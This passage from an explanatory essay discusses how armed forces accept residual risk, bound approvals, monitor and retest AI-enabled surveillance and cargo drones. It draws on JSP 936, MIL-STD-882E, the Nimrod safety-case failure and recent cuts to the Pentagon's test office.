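The guidebook also recommends that teams document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. After a drone has crossed a fence, the people who approved its use have a reason to decide that one crossing had always been acceptable.

### Who accepts the risk that remains?

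A named person must accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after design measures and tests. Under JSP 936, the level of approval depends on how serious the remaining ethical risk is, including the risk of physical harm. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to department-wide bodies such as its investment committee. The Army, Navy or other organisation concerned can approve moderate and minor risks.

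Each of these organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and every major one has done so, according to the UK Defence Journal. When a system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This prevents a development team from handing over a drone and leaving its new owners to discover its weaknesses.

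However, the Ministry of Defence's definition of residual risk creates a problem, because teams rate that risk on the assumption that their controls are in place and working as intended. If the surveillance drone's position check works, the remaining risk looks minor and a fairly junior official might approve it, but that check is the control most in doubt. Teams could rate the risk a second time without the least certain control. If the rating rises sharply, a more senior person should decide.

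In the United States, the military's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts risks into four levels. A service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Users should have a say because the drone could injure them, but nobody in this arrangement represents civilians who live nearby.

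The officer who signs off on the system needs more than a failure rate. JSP 936 requires a model to come with information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses, and the risk owner must be told about any remaining vulnerabilities. For the surveillance drone, the number of flights also matters. At a rate of 1 crossing in 500 flights, the chance of at least one crossing is 18% over 100 flights and 86% over 1,000. An officer might accept the first risk but not the second. She should also hear how far outside the fence the drone could go, who lives there, which assumption the engineers trust least, and whether any of them objected.

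### Approval with limits

An approval need not cover everything the drone can do. JSP 936 requires measures that bound a system's behaviour so that people can estimate its risks better, and says that these can restrict its place, time or function. An approval for the surveillance drone might read:

- Unarmed surveillance only, with software version 3.2.
- Two named areas, each at least 1 km across and out of range of known enemy transmitters.
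- Flights in temperatures above freezing.
- Expiry after 100 flights or 90 days, whichever comes first.

Each limit addresses a problem identified in the case. The ban on use in freezing weather deals with the slow brakes, and the ban on use near transmitters removes the main reason the third claim failed. An officer in the field can check all four limits without understanding the neural network.

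An expiry date means that someone has to decide to renew the approval, so it can't last for years just because nobody decided to end it. But the date achieves little if officers repeatedly renew the approval without reading the flight records.

### What should happen after fielding?

Some of the best evidence about a drone can be gathered only after it enters service. The Department of Defense's manual mentions monitoring, automatic alerts, a way to return to earlier software, and ways to disengage a fielded system. British rules require teams to monitor both the AI's performance and whether it is still within its operating conditions. The two can differ because a drone outside those conditions may still perform well for weeks by luck.

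Besides crossings, the drone's logs should record its software version, every intervention by the monitor, every disagreement between its navigation sources and every emergency landing. Units also need to report how many flights they made, because three incidents in 100 flights are a much worse sign than three in 10,000. If a unit reports no incidents, it may have stopped looking for them.

The army then has to decide which results would lead it to withdraw approval. If it withdraws approval after a single crossing, a drone that crosses the fence on average once in 500 flights, the limit in the top claim, would lose its approval within 500 flights about 63% of the time. If the army instead waits for four crossings in 500 flights, it would wrongly withdraw approval from this drone only about 2% of the time. But if the true rate has risen to 1 in 100, the army would miss the problem about 26%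 of the time, and it would have to let the drone cross the fence four times before acting.

The army can get an earlier warning by checking the assumptions. The second claim is that the monitor intervenes on fewer than 5% of flights. If it intervenes on 40 of the first 500, or 8%, that claim is almost certainly false, even if no drone has crossed. The army can then investigate before the extra approaches lead to a crossing.

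A single event can also justify an immediate stop if it shows that the argument is wrong. If a drone stops 45 m outside the fence while its monitor records a normal flight, it has failed in a way the argument does not allow for. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires staff to take it out of use until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. This rule is clear only if the bounds are clear, which is another reason to write them down beforehand.

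### Which changes reopen the case?

Under JSP 936, testing after an update must cover old behaviour as well as new. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses an ability it had before. Staff must also show that performance is still satisfactory after substantive changes to the surrounding system, such as a new processor or operating system. In the United States, the programme manager must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more operational testing.

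An assurance case helps with this because it shows which claims depend on the thing that changed:

| Change to the surveillance drone | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's map | None, if the display cannot affect the drone |
| Retrained neural network | 2, because it may approach the fence more often |
| New brakes | 1 and 3 |
| New navigation unit | 1 and 3 |
| Same drone, different country | 2 and 4, and perhaps 1 and 3 |

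The last row involves no new software. The American manual covers such cases by requiring a plan to identify changes in the environment, as well as in the design, that may call for new tests.

The first row depends on code isolation, the Department of Defense's term for keeping critical software separate from the rest. Teams can then test most updates lightly and save full tests for the critical parts. This works only if the separation covers everything the critical software might share with the rest. If the map display runs on the same processor as the monitor and slows it by 0.3 seconds, the drone travels another 6 m before it brakes, and the 65 m margin is no longer enough. Isolation also costs more at the start and is hard to add to a system whose parts already depend on each other.

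### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the aircraft for decades. The Nimrod's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, should have identified this danger.

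In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and the work had become largely a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the safety case as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% were unclassified.

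A favourable safety case has little value if the team would probably have produced one for an unsafe system too. Suppose one system in ten is unsafe, and a team produces a favourable case for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. A favourable case then lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.6%. If a tougher process cut the 80% to 20%, the chance would fall to about 2.3%. The two cases might look identical on paper, so a reader has to ask how hard the team tried to prove itself wrong.

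One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail in this way, and Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for risk instead of trying to demonstrate safety. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written within the organisation that would use them. Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with 27 versions of a program, argued similarly in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe.

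There is some evidence that a fresh search for problems can help. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, but before its flight tests, a team of experts carried out STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from possible harms. According to the Department of Defense, they found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For example, it was sometimes unclear how people and the machine would hand over control, and the manoeuvre meant to make this handover safe might not have been safe. This shows that the required processes had missed a great deal. It does not prove that STPA is better than other methods, since a second team using any method might have found some of the same issues.

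The remedies can conflict. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter cases, but the York method adds an argument about confidence at each important point, and every recorded objection adds pages. A team could put the main argument, the weakest assumptions and the unanswered objections in a few pages for the person who signs, and keep the rest for specialists. It could also give an independent group the money, time and access to attack the case, and let that group report directly to the person who signs.

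### Delay also costs lives

Soldiers who need a drone today may die while officials improve its assurance case. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested about 1,200 MRAPs, trucks designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not begin buying them in large numbers until 2007, and many troops died in less protected vehicles in the meantime. This example is stronger evidence that delays can kill than that testing causes them, because the delay came mainly from decisions about what to buy.

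Armed forces have also suffered from too little testing. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads, partly to save money. The torpedoes ran too deep and their detonators often failed. Submarine crews risked their lives to fire defective torpedoes, and the Navy took until late 1943 to correct the main faults.

Staged fielding is a compromise in which a few units use the system first and others follow if it does well. Suppose supply convoys lose ten soldiers a month and cargo drones would save eight of them. There is a one in five chance that the drones have a hidden fault, which would kill 200 people if the whole force used them and 20 if a tenth of it did. Six more months of tests would certainly find the fault. The expected number of avoidable deaths, leaving out the time needed for repairs, is:

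| Plan | From delay | From the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for six more months | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Field everywhere now | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Give a tenth of the force drones for two months, and the fault always appears then | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| The same, but the fault appears then only half the time | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| The same, but the fault appears only once the whole force has drones | 14 | 40 | 54 |

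Fielding the drones in stages is the best plan if the first units are likely to reveal the fault, but the worst if they cannot. The second case is a real danger in war, because an enemy who finds a way to bring down the drones may wait to use it until every unit depends on them. Staging also does little to reveal a fault that appears only in winter if the first stage covers only June and July.

The totals also give every death the same weight. Early fielding benefits the soldiers in the convoys, but a falling drone may hit civilians who gain nothing from early fielding. Even if an officer accepts the risk for her own troops, there is a limit to the risk she is entitled to accept for those civilians, however urgent the need.

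Urgency is a better reason to approve a system for limited use than to accept weak evidence for wider use. An army could allow 100 flights over an empty valley next week with much less evidence than it would need for 10,000 flights over towns, and it could use the first flights to gather evidence for the rest.

### Fewer people to check

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that people outside the programmes that buy weapons would judge whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. In December 2024 the office issued its manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For systems on the office's oversight list, the director has the power to approve any departure from the manual's procedures.

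In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Two months earlier, CNAS had urged the department to establish a technically grounded framework for AI and autonomous systems across the armed forces.

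The Pentagon continued some of its work on the subject after the cuts. A separate office, which deals with tests during development, published the guidebook on autonomous systems that September. But the guidebook's advice is optional and written mainly for testers at an earlier stage.

By September 2026 the pressure for speed had increased. In his order on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth told officials to reuse approvals and test results from elsewhere in the government. This can save months when the conditions match, but someone has to check that they do, and an independent office with half the staff can check fewer such claims. The order is not evidence that the cuts have let faulty weapons through. To establish that, investigators would have to compare the faults units found in service before and after 2025, allowing for the greater autonomy of the newer systems. The smaller office also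 has to extend its manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning when test methods mature.
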